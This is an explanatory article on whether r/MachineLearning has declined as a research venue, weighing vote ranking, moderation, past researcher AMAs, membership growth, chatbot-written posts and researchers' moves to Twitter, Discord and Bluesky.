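# The decline of r/MachineLearning as a research venue

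## What r/MachineLearning offered researchers and how it is run

r/MachineLearning is a discussion forum on Reddit, the American website whose users post links and text, vote on one another's posts and comment beneath them. Its subject is machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out by hand. The Hive Index's *About r/MachineLearning*, a page in a directory of online communities, puts the membership at about 3.1 million. In the 2010s some of the best-known researchers in the field answered strangers' questions on Reddit, several of them in this forum. Many users now say that the researchers have left. Some of them blame a flood of newcomers, some the pull of other platforms, and some the changes that Reddit made to its policies in 2023. Others deny that the forum has declined at all and hold that it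 simply does a different job now.

The dispute is about r/MachineLearning as a research venue, a place where researchers present work, criticise it and answer questions about it. Unlike a journal, it has no editors who accept or reject papers. A forum can be large and busy and still be a poor research venue, so membership figures alone do little to resolve the dispute.

### How votes rank posts

Reddit consists of many thousands of subreddits, each a forum on one subject with its own rules. Anyone with an account can vote a post up or down, and a professor's vote counts as much as a beginner's. The votes help determine how high a post appears on the page, and so how many people see it.

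Until 2017 Reddit published the code that ran the site. For a post with more votes up than down, the standard ranking in that code came to this:

score = log₁₀(v) + t / 45,000

Here v is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, and t is the time of posting in seconds. Because of the logarithm, the first ten net votes raise a post's score as much as the next ninety. The second term favors newer posts. A post that is 45,000 seconds (twelve and a half hours) old needs ten times the net votes of a brand-new one to rank equally, and a post twice that age needs a hundred times as many. Reddit has since changed its ranking, so the formula is a guide only to the forum's earlier years.

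Such a rule favors posts that members can judge quickly. A member can judge a picture or video in ten seconds, but checking whether a new training method really beats the old one may take an afternoon, and only a small share of members could do it. By the time they have finished reading, the post has probably sunk in the ranking. This can happen even if everyone votes carefully, because more people can judge the picture than the method.

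The forum's old rankings fit this reasoning, though not perfectly. The data science site KDnuggets used to list the most popular posts each month, and its *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, October* (2016) puts in first place a set of images synthesised from Yahoo's nudity detector. A list of the year's top posts, which TechFeed reposted, includes a cartoon about linear regression and a joke in which a programmer solves a trivial interview exercise with Google's machine learning software. Research also ranked highly. The October list includes differentiable neural computers, a DeepMind design that joins a neural network to an external memory, and a question session with Google's researchers took first place for the year. A collection of PhD-level courses, listed with 316 votes in KDnuggets' *Top /r/MachineLearning Posts, September* (2016), falls in between, because the material was advanced but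 members could upvote it without taking any of the courses.

Votes also depend on who is voting. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017) examined a large sample of comments from 11 popular subreddits that differed in subject, audience and strictness of moderation. Its models used features such as sentiment and relevance to identify the top replies with great precision. Scores this predictable probably reflect a crowd's taste at least as much as its considered judgement. *Tweeting AI* (2017) gives a rough picture of the crowd on Reddit. It collected the latest 100 posts of each of the 5,382 Reddit users in its sample of posts about AI. On average, 44% of a user's posts were about life and politics, and 25% were about training neural networks and intelligence. These users may not be representative of r/MachineLearning's members, but they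 look like a general public with a strong technical interest. The study also found technical depth in their posts about AI, and suggested that Reddit's lack of a length limit might explain it.

### Moderators, tags and redirections

Moderators keep the votes in check. They are unpaid users who set and enforce a subreddit's rules and can remove posts, however popular. The fullest description outside Reddit of their work on r/MachineLearning is *r/MachineLearning*, a summary by the consultancy AI Expert Network. It gives few sources, so its account of daily practice deserves some caution.

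By that account, members start each title with a tag: [R] for research, usually a paper; [D] for a discussion or question; [P] for the member's own project; and [N] for news. Readers who want only papers can skip the rest. Posts must be relevant to machine learning, and moderators generally remove memes and rants. Members can advertise products, blogs and video channels in a recurring self-promotion thread. The first rule is "Be nice". Moderating the forum takes work, and AI Expert Network mentions one long-serving moderator who carried out hundreds of actions a month. The forum's standards depended largely on the spare time of a few people, so Reddit's dispute with its moderators in 2023 is relevant to the question of decline.

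The rules also send whole subjects to other forums. The forum's description, which the Hive Index reproduces, directs beginners to r/MLQuestions or r/LearnMachineLearning and career questions to r/cscareerquestions. It sends discussion of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area) to r/singularity and requests for data to r/datasets. In turn, the description of the beginners' forum in The Hive Index's *r/learnmachinelearning* points members with research to r/MachineLearning. This arrangement works only if newcomers read the description before they post and experts visit the beginners' forums to answer questions. AI Expert Network reports that experienced members often visit r/MLQuestions but gives no figures.

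Software automatically posts a recurring Simple Questions thread, where members can ask basic questions in the comments instead of starting a post for each. Beginners can still get answers, but fifty questions take up only one line of the front page, leaving papers with less competition.

The shared thread makes it harder for people to get their questions answered. When a question has its own post, a specialist scrolling past may recognise the problem from the title and stop to help. In the shared thread, the question is one comment among many, and specialists have little reason to open a thread with "simple" in its name. Some of the questions will not be simple, either. A student who asks why a network stops learning halfway through training may think the matter elementary when it would puzzle someone with ten years' experience. It is unclear how often such questions go unanswered, so it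 is hard to say whether the tidier front page is worth it.

### Researchers answering in public

The forum's reputation among researchers owed much to its AMAs ("ask me anything" sessions), in which users post questions and a guest answers them in the thread. Yann LeCun, who had recently become head of Facebook's AI research, held one on 15 May 2014. The next day, the research blog Nuit Blanche reported it in *Reddit, Meetups* (2014), under a heading that included the question of whether this was a new way to communicate.

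LeCun's AMA meant that a student with no travel budget could now read the kind of opinions that researchers share at conferences but rarely print. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun compares the work of the Toronto, Montreal and New York groups, which together had kept neural networks alive. He called the concept of Boltzmann machines, a type of network that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto favoured, beautiful, but said that they did not scale well and added, "I totally hate sampling." *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014) highlights his advice that students take as much mathematics and physics as possible, and think about a problem before reading what others have written on it.

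More sessions followed that year. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley statistician, used one to add titles to a reading list of statistics textbooks that had circulated online for years. Hinton held his in November. KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) describes questions ranging from technical details of deep networks to their biological inspiration and Hinton's philosophy of research.

Guests also had to face criticism. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group had won several competitions with its neural networks, took questions in March 2015. The most popular question was why the group did not post the code others needed to reproduce those wins. The questioner called the results impressive but "almost always not helpful for pushing the research forward". Schmidhuber replied that the group had published plenty of open-source code, including the PyBrain library, and he kept answering questions for days, according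 to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. Voting served research well here, because members could see that the question was fair without understanding the networks, and their votes made it hard to overlook.

Companies then began to send whole teams. Futurism lists seven people from OpenAI, then a new non-profit, who answered questions in 2016, including Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman. The Google Brain team followed on 11 August, in a session that Search Engine Roundtable's *The Google Brain Team To Answer Questions On Machine Learning Tomorrow* (2016) announced the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA* reported that team members discussed their relations with DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, and their views on quantum computers. Even at the height of the forum's standing, the audience included people hoping to enter the field as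 well as specialists. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016) counted around 40 questions, about 5% of the total, on the education needed for a career in machine learning.

The session most clearly useful as a research source took place in January 2019, after DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players of the video game StarCraft II. Oriol Vinyals and David Silver, who led the work, answered questions on r/MachineLearning while the journal paper was still in preparation. Among other things, they explained that a term in the training objective kept the program trying human-like moves throughout training, which made unusual strategies easier to discover than if it had started by playing only against itself. Korzekwa, an analyst outside the company, later cited the thread in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), much as one would cite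 a paper's appendix, for the fact that a single version of the program had practiced for up to 200 years of play, or about 10 million games at ten minutes each.

In July 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm took questions about Pluribus, their poker program. Tencent Cloud's *1小时赢1000美元的AI赌神是怎样炼成的?* ("How was the AI card shark that wins $1,000 an hour made?", 2019) reported more than 130 replies. Outside accounts name r/MachineLearning as the location of the Hinton, Google Brain and AlphaStar sessions. They say only that the others took place on Reddit, though r/MachineLearning is the natural place given the subject.

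AI Expert Network, a consultancy, reports that authors often joined threads about their own papers to answer questions. This habit matters more to the argument over decline than AMAs with famous guests, because it would show researchers using the forum as part of their normal work. The consultancy gives no count or dates, so its report cannot show whether authors took part less often over time.

### The 2020 dispute over toxicity

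In the summer of 2020, a Reddit post listed eight "toxicity problems" in the machine learning community. It received about 3,300 upvotes and nearly 600 comments within a week, according to Synced's *Viral Post Highlights ‘Toxicity Problems’ in the Machine Learning Community* (2020). Synced does not name the subreddit, but it was very probably r/MachineLearning, given the subject and the size of the response.

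Much of the post concerned publishing. It called peer review "broken" and complained of a "cut-throat publish-or-perish mentality" and the worship of famous names. It also criticized how double-blind review works at machine learning conferences. Authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identity, but many authors also put their papers on arXiv, a public server for manuscripts, with their names attached. Synced cites a 2017 study in which 56% of that year's papers had appeared there before or during review. A reviewer can therefore find out that a paper comes from a renowned laboratory, and may go easier on it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had similar worries and had proposed that papers go first to a fast journal, from which conferences would then choose.

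The more heated part was about a quarrel on Twitter. A Duke University tool that reconstructs sharp faces from blurred ones had turned a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun's comments on the cause led to a week of argument with Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, who saw "a pattern of marginalization" in how LeCun's remarks had become the focus. LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter. The Reddit post accepted that the remarks might have been "insensitive" but judged the backlash excessive, and argued that treating every negative comment as a matter of race and gender poisons scientific discussion.

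The post's author blamed critics who were too quick to accuse. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, also thought the field had become disrespectful, but he saw the problem as its failure to welcome everyone. In a Twitter thread that week, he wrote that the community "has a problem with inclusiveness" and warned that a field without diversity would overlook problems that affect other people.

Unlike the AMAs, the episode shows how researchers could use the forum to criticise people with power over their careers. Reddit users can write under pseudonyms, so a junior researcher could criticise reviewers and laboratory heads without risking a job. LeCun, Gebru and Dean had made their arguments on Twitter under their own names. The episode also shows how voting could favour a broad topic over a research paper. Anyone who had ever had a paper rejected could have an opinion on peer review, and the post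 collected far more upvotes than the few hundred that a well-received paper drew by AI Expert Network's estimate.

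## The view that newcomers and chatbot-era posts crowded researchers out

Many people who think researchers have left r/MachineLearning blame the subreddit's size. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) traces this kind of complaint to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates Reddit. New university students got access to Usenet each September and annoyed the regulars until they learned the customs or left. In September 1993, the internet provider America Online gave all its members access, and newcomers permanently overwhelmed the groups. Internet users call this the "Eternal September".

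### How growth could drive specialists away

The argument starts with votes, because growth in a forum's membership can by itself push a technical paper down the rankings. In a hypothetical forum of 10,000 members, half are specialists, and one in 500 of those who can follow a post upvotes it. A technical paper gets 10 votes from the specialists, and a clever demonstration gets 20 from everyone. Under the ranking formula that Reddit published until 2017, the demonstration's extra votes offset a little under four hours of age, so the paper stays near the top. If the forum grows to a million members but still has only 5,000 specialists, the paper gets the same 10 votes while the demonstration gets 2,000. The demonstration can then be 29 hours older than the paper and still rank level with it.

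The specialists then see fewer papers and more questions they have already answered, so some stop visiting. Fewer people are left to vote for a paper or give its author a useful reply. Authors then have less reason to post, and the forum gets worse for the specialists who stayed. This loop could continue after the influx had ended, which matters because the influx into r/MachineLearning has slowed to very little.

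The argument is weakest in its claim that specialists find less to read, since they can still find papers through the [R] tag. But tags don't affect who comments, and an author who wants criticism from peers may care more about that than about a post's ranking.

### When the members arrived

r/MachineLearning had 2.8 million members in December 2023, according to AI Expert Network, which attributes the figure to Reddit's stock-market filing. The yearly gains listed by The Hive Index, a directory, add up to the same total by then and to about 3.1 million by November 2026. The directory has a similar series for r/learnmachinelearning, the beginners' forum.

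| Year | Members gained, r/MachineLearning | Members gained, r/learnmachinelearning |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 106,000 | 18,000 |
| 2018 | 338,000 | 27,000 |
| 2019 | 335,000 | 72,000 |
| 2020 | 686,000 | 85,000 |
| 2024 | 96,000 | 93,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 | 126,000 |
| 2026, to November | 74,000 | 100,000 |

The directory has no entries for r/MachineLearning in 2021 or 2022 and shows a gain of 1.3 million for 2023. That figure must cover all three years, or the total would be too high. The average gain is about 430,000 a year, well below the gain in 2020.

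Half of today's members had joined by the end of 2020, so ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, cannot have started the influx. Growth did not quickly drive away famous guests either. By these figures, the forum had fewer than 20,000 members at the end of 2014, the year of Hinton's AMA, and just over half a million when the AlphaStar team answered questions in January 2019. But an AMA is a special occasion, and a company may welcome a huge audience that would put off a researcher who only wants to argue about a proof.

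Beginners' habits seem to have changed since then. In 2020 r/MachineLearning gained eight members for every one who joined the beginners' forum, r/learnmachinelearning, but in 2025 the beginners' forum gained nearly twice as many as r/MachineLearning. Over the twelve months to November 2026, r/MachineLearning added about 82,000 members, or roughly 3%. r/learnmachinelearning added about 120,000 to reach 690,000, a rise of 21% according to The Hive Index. Newcomers may finally be following the rules and joining the forum meant for them. Reddit may also have changed which forums it suggests to new accounts, which could produce the same figures even if beginners' preferences stayed the same.

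Membership is a poor measure of activity because someone who joined in 2018 and never came back still counts. In July 2013, for example, Reddit made r/Books a "default" forum, which every new account joined automatically. The number of subscribers rose sharply, but Lin and colleagues found that the number of people commenting each month fell by about 9% over the following year.

The Hive Index uses software to sort recent posts roughly by theme. On r/MachineLearning, it counted 53 requests for advice, 23 requests for solutions and three posts of self-promotion. These counts partly fit the crowding view, but the software does not separate researchers' requests for advice from beginners'. A doctoral student asking how to answer a hostile reviewer would be counted the same way as someone choosing a first textbook.

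### Complaints and the founding of r/mlscaling

Dated complaints about r/MachineLearning by identifiable researchers are hard to find outside Reddit, whether from before or after ChatGPT's release. Signed comments by researchers and other close observers elsewhere are mostly about related problems.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, founded the subreddit r/mlscaling in 2020. The tweet and forum description that explain its purpose do not mention the quality of r/MachineLearning, so they do not show that a specialist left because of it. The listing of LessWrong posts on GreaterWrong (2020) dates the announcement to 30 October. A tweet from the same day, preserved in Twitter statistics that Gwern (2021) put online, gives the reason as "Getting hard to keep track of all the links". The forum's description on Gwern's site, *ML Scaling Subreddit*, limits it to work with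 very large models and datasets, which it compares to high-energy physics because such work needs specialised methods and large investments.

A year later, Gwern did complain about uninformed discussion, commenting on *My ML Scaling bibliography* (2021) that many people discussing a paper on scaling apparently "don't know what real scaling law research looks like". Gwern recommended r/mlscaling as an excellent resource. Gwern wrote this 13 months before ChatGPT was released and didn't identify the forum where those people were discussing the paper. Still, the comment is an example of a specialist directing readers to a smaller venue out of disappointment with a wider discussion.

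Small forums have advantages for this purpose. Reddit users interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) said that small subreddits can manage with few rules because members correct one another and troublemakers find them less attractive. One said that "the more users you get, the more strict the rules". Strict rules kept the content good but made it harder to build a community. Reddit also normally grows by communities splitting off. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) counted 3,599 active subreddits in 2011 and 62,053 in 2020, while the average number of active users in each stayed between about 3,100 and 4,100. A researcher who moved to r/mlscaling may therefore not have been dissatisfied with r/MachineLearning.

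### Posts about chatbots and posts written by them

Complaints about the chatbot era often fail to distinguish posts about chatbots from posts written by them. A post about chatbots can be good research, since the large language models behind them are now a central subject of the field. Such posts also don't dominate the forum. The Hive Index's software classified 14 recent posts under language models and 32 under "struggling".

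Chatbot-written posts worried moderators from the start. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restricted such material (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2023). Nine said that it fell below their forum's standards. The most relevant case for a research venue is probably r/AskHistorians, where specialists answer the public's questions. One of its moderators called the machine-written answers "truthy-seeming", because they came with fake citations and looked well researched. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency described companies passing off advertising as research. Moderators had no reliable detector, so they relied on signs in the writing and the account's behaviour, which took time and sometimes misled them. Not everyone was alarmed, and the r/CryptoCurrency moderator thought the problem had calmed down since early 2023.

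Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Rules?* that the number of subreddits with rules on AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024. Only 1.2% of all subreddits had such a rule by the end of that period, but 17% of the largest 1% did, a group that almost certainly includes r/MachineLearning. It is unclear whether r/MachineLearning had such a rule in 2025 or 2026.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) estimated how much machine-written text had reached Reddit by running a detector over long posts and comments posted on 51 large subreddits between 2022 and 2024. The detector uses a small language model to check how predictable a text is compared with slightly altered versions of it, because machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable. The study flagged a text only when the detector was at least 99% confident. Flagged texts were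 rare overall, but reached 6.3% of long comments on r/askscience in July 2023 and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. The rate on r/MachineLearning is unknown, and the data end before the current generation of models, so the figures are best read as a record of the early years.

Voting did little to filter out machine-written comments. La Cava and colleagues compared their scores with those of human comments in 102 cases, each covering one subreddit in one month. The scores differed reliably in 26 cases, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. If r/MachineLearning's users vote the same way, removing such posts falls to its few moderators.

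For a research forum, though, machine-generated papers and projects may be a bigger problem than machine-generated comments. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) reports that a coding agent given a few earlier papers and an outline of the research process can produce a plausible workshop submission after a few hours of computing. Raffel is writing about formal publication, but posts tagged [R] or [P] don't go through peer review. Producing something that looked like a result used to take weeks, which gave readers some reason to take it seriously. Now it may take an afternoon, while a specialist needs as long as ever to check it.

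Chatbots could also have made the forum better for specialists by answering beginners' questions before anyone posted them. Something similar happened at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that ChatGPT cut the site's daily traffic by about 12%. Newer users were the most likely to leave, and the remaining questions were more complex, judging by the number of long words in them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* also reports that routine questions moved to AI tools while novel ones still needed people.

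However, Burtch and colleagues found no decline in posting on Reddit's programming forums. They suggest that people also go there to socialize. Their data end in March 2023 and count posts regardless of who wrote them, so a forum where beginners replaced experts one for one would look unchanged.

Studies of Stack Overflow reach different conclusions about how experts responded. According to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, the decline affected novices and experts alike, and post quality did not fall significantly. But according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland found that high-reputation users began to withdraw faster in 2022. In TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'*, Ching attributes this to "signal compression": once anyone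 can produce an expert-looking answer, real experts get less recognition and see less point in contributing. If so, chatbots could drive specialists out of a forum even if it gained no new members. However, ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of 2022, so it may not explain a withdrawal that sped up that year. The explanation also applies better to people who answer routine questions than to researchers who present their own work.

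### What happened to other forums that grew

The best test of the crowding view comes from forums that grew for reasons outside their control. Lin and colleagues studied more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits that Reddit made defaults in 2013 and 2014. One of them, r/NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to over three million in a year, far faster than r/MachineLearning ever did.

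The forums coped well. The average comment score fell by about a third of a point in the months around the change, then settled about 0.3 points above its old level. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the topics did not become more like those on the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted many comments. But growth did concentrate attention on a smaller share of the posts, which makes it harder for a paper with a small natural audience to attract comments.

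These results count against the idea that growth generally ruins forums, but they are much weaker evidence about specialists. A score can rise because more people are voting, and it reflects the tastes of whoever is there. If specialists left and beginners upvoted one another, the average score would go up. The study did not separate old members from new ones, and it notes that the pattern may differ in niche forums.

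A simple model from the same study helps to show what whole-forum figures can hide. If a share p of active users leaves each month and c new ones arrive, then

next month's users = (1 − p) × this month's users + c

and the number settles at c / p. The model treats all users alike, but it can be applied to specialists alone. If 100 specialists arrive each month and 5% leave, the forum ends up with 2,000 of them. If the crowd irritates them enough to raise the leaving rate to 10%, it ends up with 1,000. Meanwhile the total can keep growing, and an outside observer would see a thriving forum.

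Moderation can help a forum survive rapid growth. The Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an "Eternal September"* reports that r/NoSleep, a forum for horror stories, grew from roughly 240,000 members to over two million in a year and stayed largely intact. Lin and colleagues cite three reasons from a study of the forum: leaders who enforced the rules consistently, members who helped, and software that supported both. But r/NoSleep's central rule is that readers must pretend the stories are true, and any volunteer can spot when someone breaks it. A moderator needs far more knowledge to see that a paper compares its method with a badly tuned rival.

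A science forum can also lose its researchers for reasons largely unrelated to newcomers. r/science, with nearly 19 million users, used to host a popular series of AMAs with academics. The series ended after Reddit changed how it ranked posts, which left the sessions competing with animal pictures, according to The Electrochemical Society's *Reddit's "Ask Me Anything" Demise an Upset to Science Community*. Users' tastes played a part, but those users were already there before the ranking change.

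### The case that the forum has a different job now

People who deny the decline can cite the same membership figures. Beginners increasingly join a separate forum, whose description directs research posts to r/MachineLearning, so the two forums are separating beginners from research much as the moderators intended. On this view, the remaining members want something that conferences and preprint servers don't offer, such as a place to discuss how the field treats the people who work in it.

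Peer review is the obvious example. It was one of several complaints in the popular 2020 post on the community's "toxicity problems", and conferences are among the five most common topics The Hive Index's software finds on the forum. Researchers also have a new reason to discuss it, since La Cava and colleagues cite estimates that language models may have produced between 6% and 17% of the reviews at leading machine learning conferences. An author who suspects that a chatbot's review got their paper rejected can say so on the forum under a pseudonym and hear from others in the same position, even if many beginners are also reading.

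This is a good defence of the forum's usefulness to researchers, but a weaker one of r/MachineLearning as a research venue, because someone can spend years there discussing reviewers without presenting or criticising a result. The membership figures and list of topics don't show how often authors still post their papers there and answer questions about them.

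## The view that other platforms drew researchers away

A researcher can stop posting on r/MachineLearning without disliking it. A doctoral student with a new paper wants people in the same field to see it, and will post it on Twitter if most of them are there. Stricter moderation or fewer beginners on Reddit would not change this. On this view, the forum would have lost its researchers even if it had been much better, though complaints about its quality may be fair.

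The argument relies on network effects, meaning that a platform becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky*, point out that these effects keep people on platforms they dislike, since anyone who leaves alone loses contacts and reach. Once a group begins to leave, the same effects make the platform less useful to those who remain. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in Times Higher Education's *X's dominance 'over' as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025) that a single go-to platform is valuable because researchers have limited time, and said that Twitter had been that platform for years.

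The forum could lose specialists without anyone leaving sooner than before. In Lin and colleagues' model, halving the number of new specialists eventually does as much damage as doubling the rate at which they leave. If half of each year's new doctoral students go straight to Twitter, the forum could end up with half as many specialists, even though each stays as long as before. Signed complaints about r/MachineLearning might be so hard to find because people who never joined don't write farewell posts, but complaints would also be scarce if nobody had left.

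### What an author gets from each platform

On Twitter, renamed X in 2023, researchers mostly post under their own names to people who have chosen to follow them. Machine learning researchers formed a loose network there that became known as ML Twitter. A well-received post about one paper brings followers, possibly including a future employer, who will see the post about the next paper. On Reddit, an unknown student's post starts with the same visibility as a professor's, which is fairer, but its success doesn't bring readers to the student's next post. If the student uses a pseudonym, employers can't connect good comments with the student's job application.

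Reddit is better than Twitter for arguing. Replies appear beneath the comment they answer, so readers can still follow a long dispute over a proof a year later. Pseudonyms also make it safer to criticise a famous laboratory. But these features mostly benefit readers, and the author decides where to present a paper. An author may reasonably prefer a thousand friendly views on Twitter to a careful list of mistakes on Reddit, even if the list would help the field more.

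Discord is a chat service where people join separate communities, called servers, and talk in channels for different subjects. It suits a group that wants to work together for weeks, but someone who hasn't joined the server won't come across the conversation.

GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, has probably taken over another of the forum's functions. *GitScholar* (2026) found that GitHub covers nearly all high-impact AI papers. Readers can often find the kind of code there that forum members had to ask for in Schmidhuber's AMA, and they can report problems on the same page, where the paper's authors are likely to see them. However, discussions on GitHub are usually about getting the code to run rather than whether the idea is good.

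### Whether attention on Twitter brings citations

Researchers could already find new papers on Twitter before r/MachineLearning's best-known AMAs. *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints* (2012) compared Twitter mentions of arXiv manuscripts with their downloads and early citations. Mentions predicted citations better than downloads did, but the correlation was based on only 70 papers and could not establish that the tweets had any effect.

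The best evidence from machine learning itself concerns two Twitter accounts that share other people's work. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for accounts with large audiences that regularly posted new manuscripts and did not focus on promoting themselves. Only those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki qualified. They collected the papers the two accounts had shared between December 2018 and October 2023 and paired each with an unshared paper from the same venue and year that had a similar topic, number of authors and author reputation.

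Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their counterparts. For papers shared by Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. To check whether the two had picked better papers, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to papers in 939 of the pairs, and found no significant difference.

They then tried to estimate how much of the gap the sharing had caused. Reviewers' scores should reflect a paper's quality but not its later fame on Twitter, so the study used them to correct for quality:

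estimated effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Y₁ is the proportion of shared papers that became highly cited, and Y₀ is the proportion of unshared papers that did. N₁ and N₀ are the corresponding proportions with high review scores. Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 41% of unshared ones became highly cited, a gap of 19 points. If 52% of shared papers and 50% of unshared ones had high review scores, the method would attribute two of those points to quality and the other 17 to sharing.

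Before the correction, shared papers in the real data were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half by citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The correction shrank these effects, but all remained reliably above zero.

The method works only if the other factors that make shared papers popular affect review scores as much as they affect citations. Hype is the most likely exception. If AK is good at spotting papers that people will talk about, and reviewers don't care about that, those papers would collect extra citations even if AK had never shared them, and the subtraction would remove none of the excess. Weissburg and colleagues list hype as an influence they could not measure, but they don't include it in their examples of influences that also affect review scores.

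A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which papers get a tweet. The study cites two such trials from outside machine learning, published in 2016 and 2023, and neither found a significant effect on citations. The effect could still differ in machine learning, where researchers rely far more on manuscripts and these two accounts had many more followers than the people in earlier studies. A post by AK seems likely to get a paper some extra readers and probably some citations, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

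Half of the papers appeared on the two accounts within a day of reaching arXiv, so an author could benefit without posting anywhere. Even a large effect would therefore not show that authors had to be on Twitter. The study supports the pull view mainly by showing where readers find papers, because an author who wants to talk to those readers has a reason to go there too.

### EleutherAI and research on Discord

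EleutherAI, an open research group that began in July 2020, is the clearest case of researchers using another platform to work in a way that Reddit could hardly support. Its first aim was to make a public equivalent of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had kept behind a paid service. The group worked on a Discord server that anyone could join (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022).

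A project usually started when a member became interested in a new paper or finding. That member ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers from the general channels. Once the plan was clear, the group could ask for time on shared computers and open its own channel. Other members dropped in to read the channel, and some helped fix bugs. The results included GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest publicly available English language model when it came out, and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text that many other groups later used.

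Phang and colleagues attribute some of this to Discord's association with video games. The tone was light, so people felt comfortable sharing half-tested guesses and failed experiments. Journals seldom publish these, and Reddit posts about failed experiments have to compete for votes with posts about successful ones.

Working in public also had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and outsiders could take an idea from the channels and publish it without credit. A doctoral student whose career depends on being first might well prefer a private chat. Other groups were more guarded. BigScience used an invitation-only Slack workspace, and LAION did much of its early work on a second, private Discord server.

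EleutherAI is weaker evidence that Discord drew researchers out of r/MachineLearning. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, so many of them had not been part of the academic community whose absence people complain about. Some became researchers through the group. Its history also casts doubt on the idea that newcomers ruin technical discussion, because the server let anyone in and its members say the discussion stayed good. But posts on a Discord server do not compete for a single front page, so a beginner's question in one channel does not push an experiment out of another.

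### Where other scientists went after Twitter changed hands

Musk's purchase of Twitter gave researchers in every field a reason to reconsider where they posted. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists say X (formerly Twitter) has lost its professional edge*, describes a study of more than 15,000 academic accounts, which found that they posted significantly less from November 2022.

Many academics on Twitter tried Mastodon, a Twitter-like network of independently run servers. A writer at the company Evolution AI, who followed more than 150 machine learning accounts, noticed many of them moving and published a list of their new addresses. But Quelle and colleagues report that most of the academics who tried Mastodon eventually went back. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) found that posts about the move received more favourites on Twitter than on Mastodon, which suggests that the audience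 had stayed on Twitter.

Bluesky, which looks and works much like the old Twitter, did better. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) reports that it grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to more than 25.9 million that December. In March 2025, Bluesky had more posts linking to that year's research than X for the first time, according to a Digital Science analysis that Times Higher Education reported. X still had far more posts about research overall.

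Shiffman and Wester (2025) surveyed 813 scientists, educators and science communicators for *Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*. About three quarters of those who had used Twitter for networking said it had become much less useful for that. About 40% of the whole sample had deleted their accounts, another 48% rarely or never used them, and 11% were still active.

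These figures don't measure what share of scientists moved, because only people who already used Bluesky could take the survey. Shiffman, a marine biologist who had publicly advised scientists to leave Twitter, also recruited respondents largely through personal accounts and contacts.

The survey is more useful on why people moved. Only 4.3% said they moved for Bluesky's benefits alone. Almost 32% mainly wanted to leave Twitter, and 60% gave both reasons. If researchers left Reddit for similar reasons, few would have left purely for what another platform offered. But Twitter's change of owner was unusually abrupt, and someone who drifted away from a subreddit over several years may have had no such grievance.

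Quelle and colleagues avoided the survey's selection problem by starting from about 300,000 academics on Twitter and looking for the same people on Bluesky. By early 2025, 18% had joined, and the share was 27% among those who had used Twitter since the start of 2024. People moved soon after their contacts did. The accounts a scholar followed had roughly ten times as much influence as the scholar's followers, and in two thirds of cases a few individual departures were enough to prompt a move.

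This kind of contagion would probably be weaker on Reddit, where people mainly follow subjects and often don't know who is behind a username. A researcher would quickly notice if a close colleague disappeared from Twitter, but might never notice that they had stopped commenting on r/MachineLearning.

### Whether machine learning researchers followed

The evidence suggests that machine learning researchers moved to Bluesky less than scholars in many other fields. Quelle and colleagues found that 15.7% of scholars in engineering and computer science joined Bluesky, compared with 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. Rates in medicine and the physical sciences were slightly lower still, so engineers and computer scientists were not uniquely attached to X. The study gives no separate figure for machine learning, and its engineering and computer science category includes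 fields as different as bridge engineering and databases.

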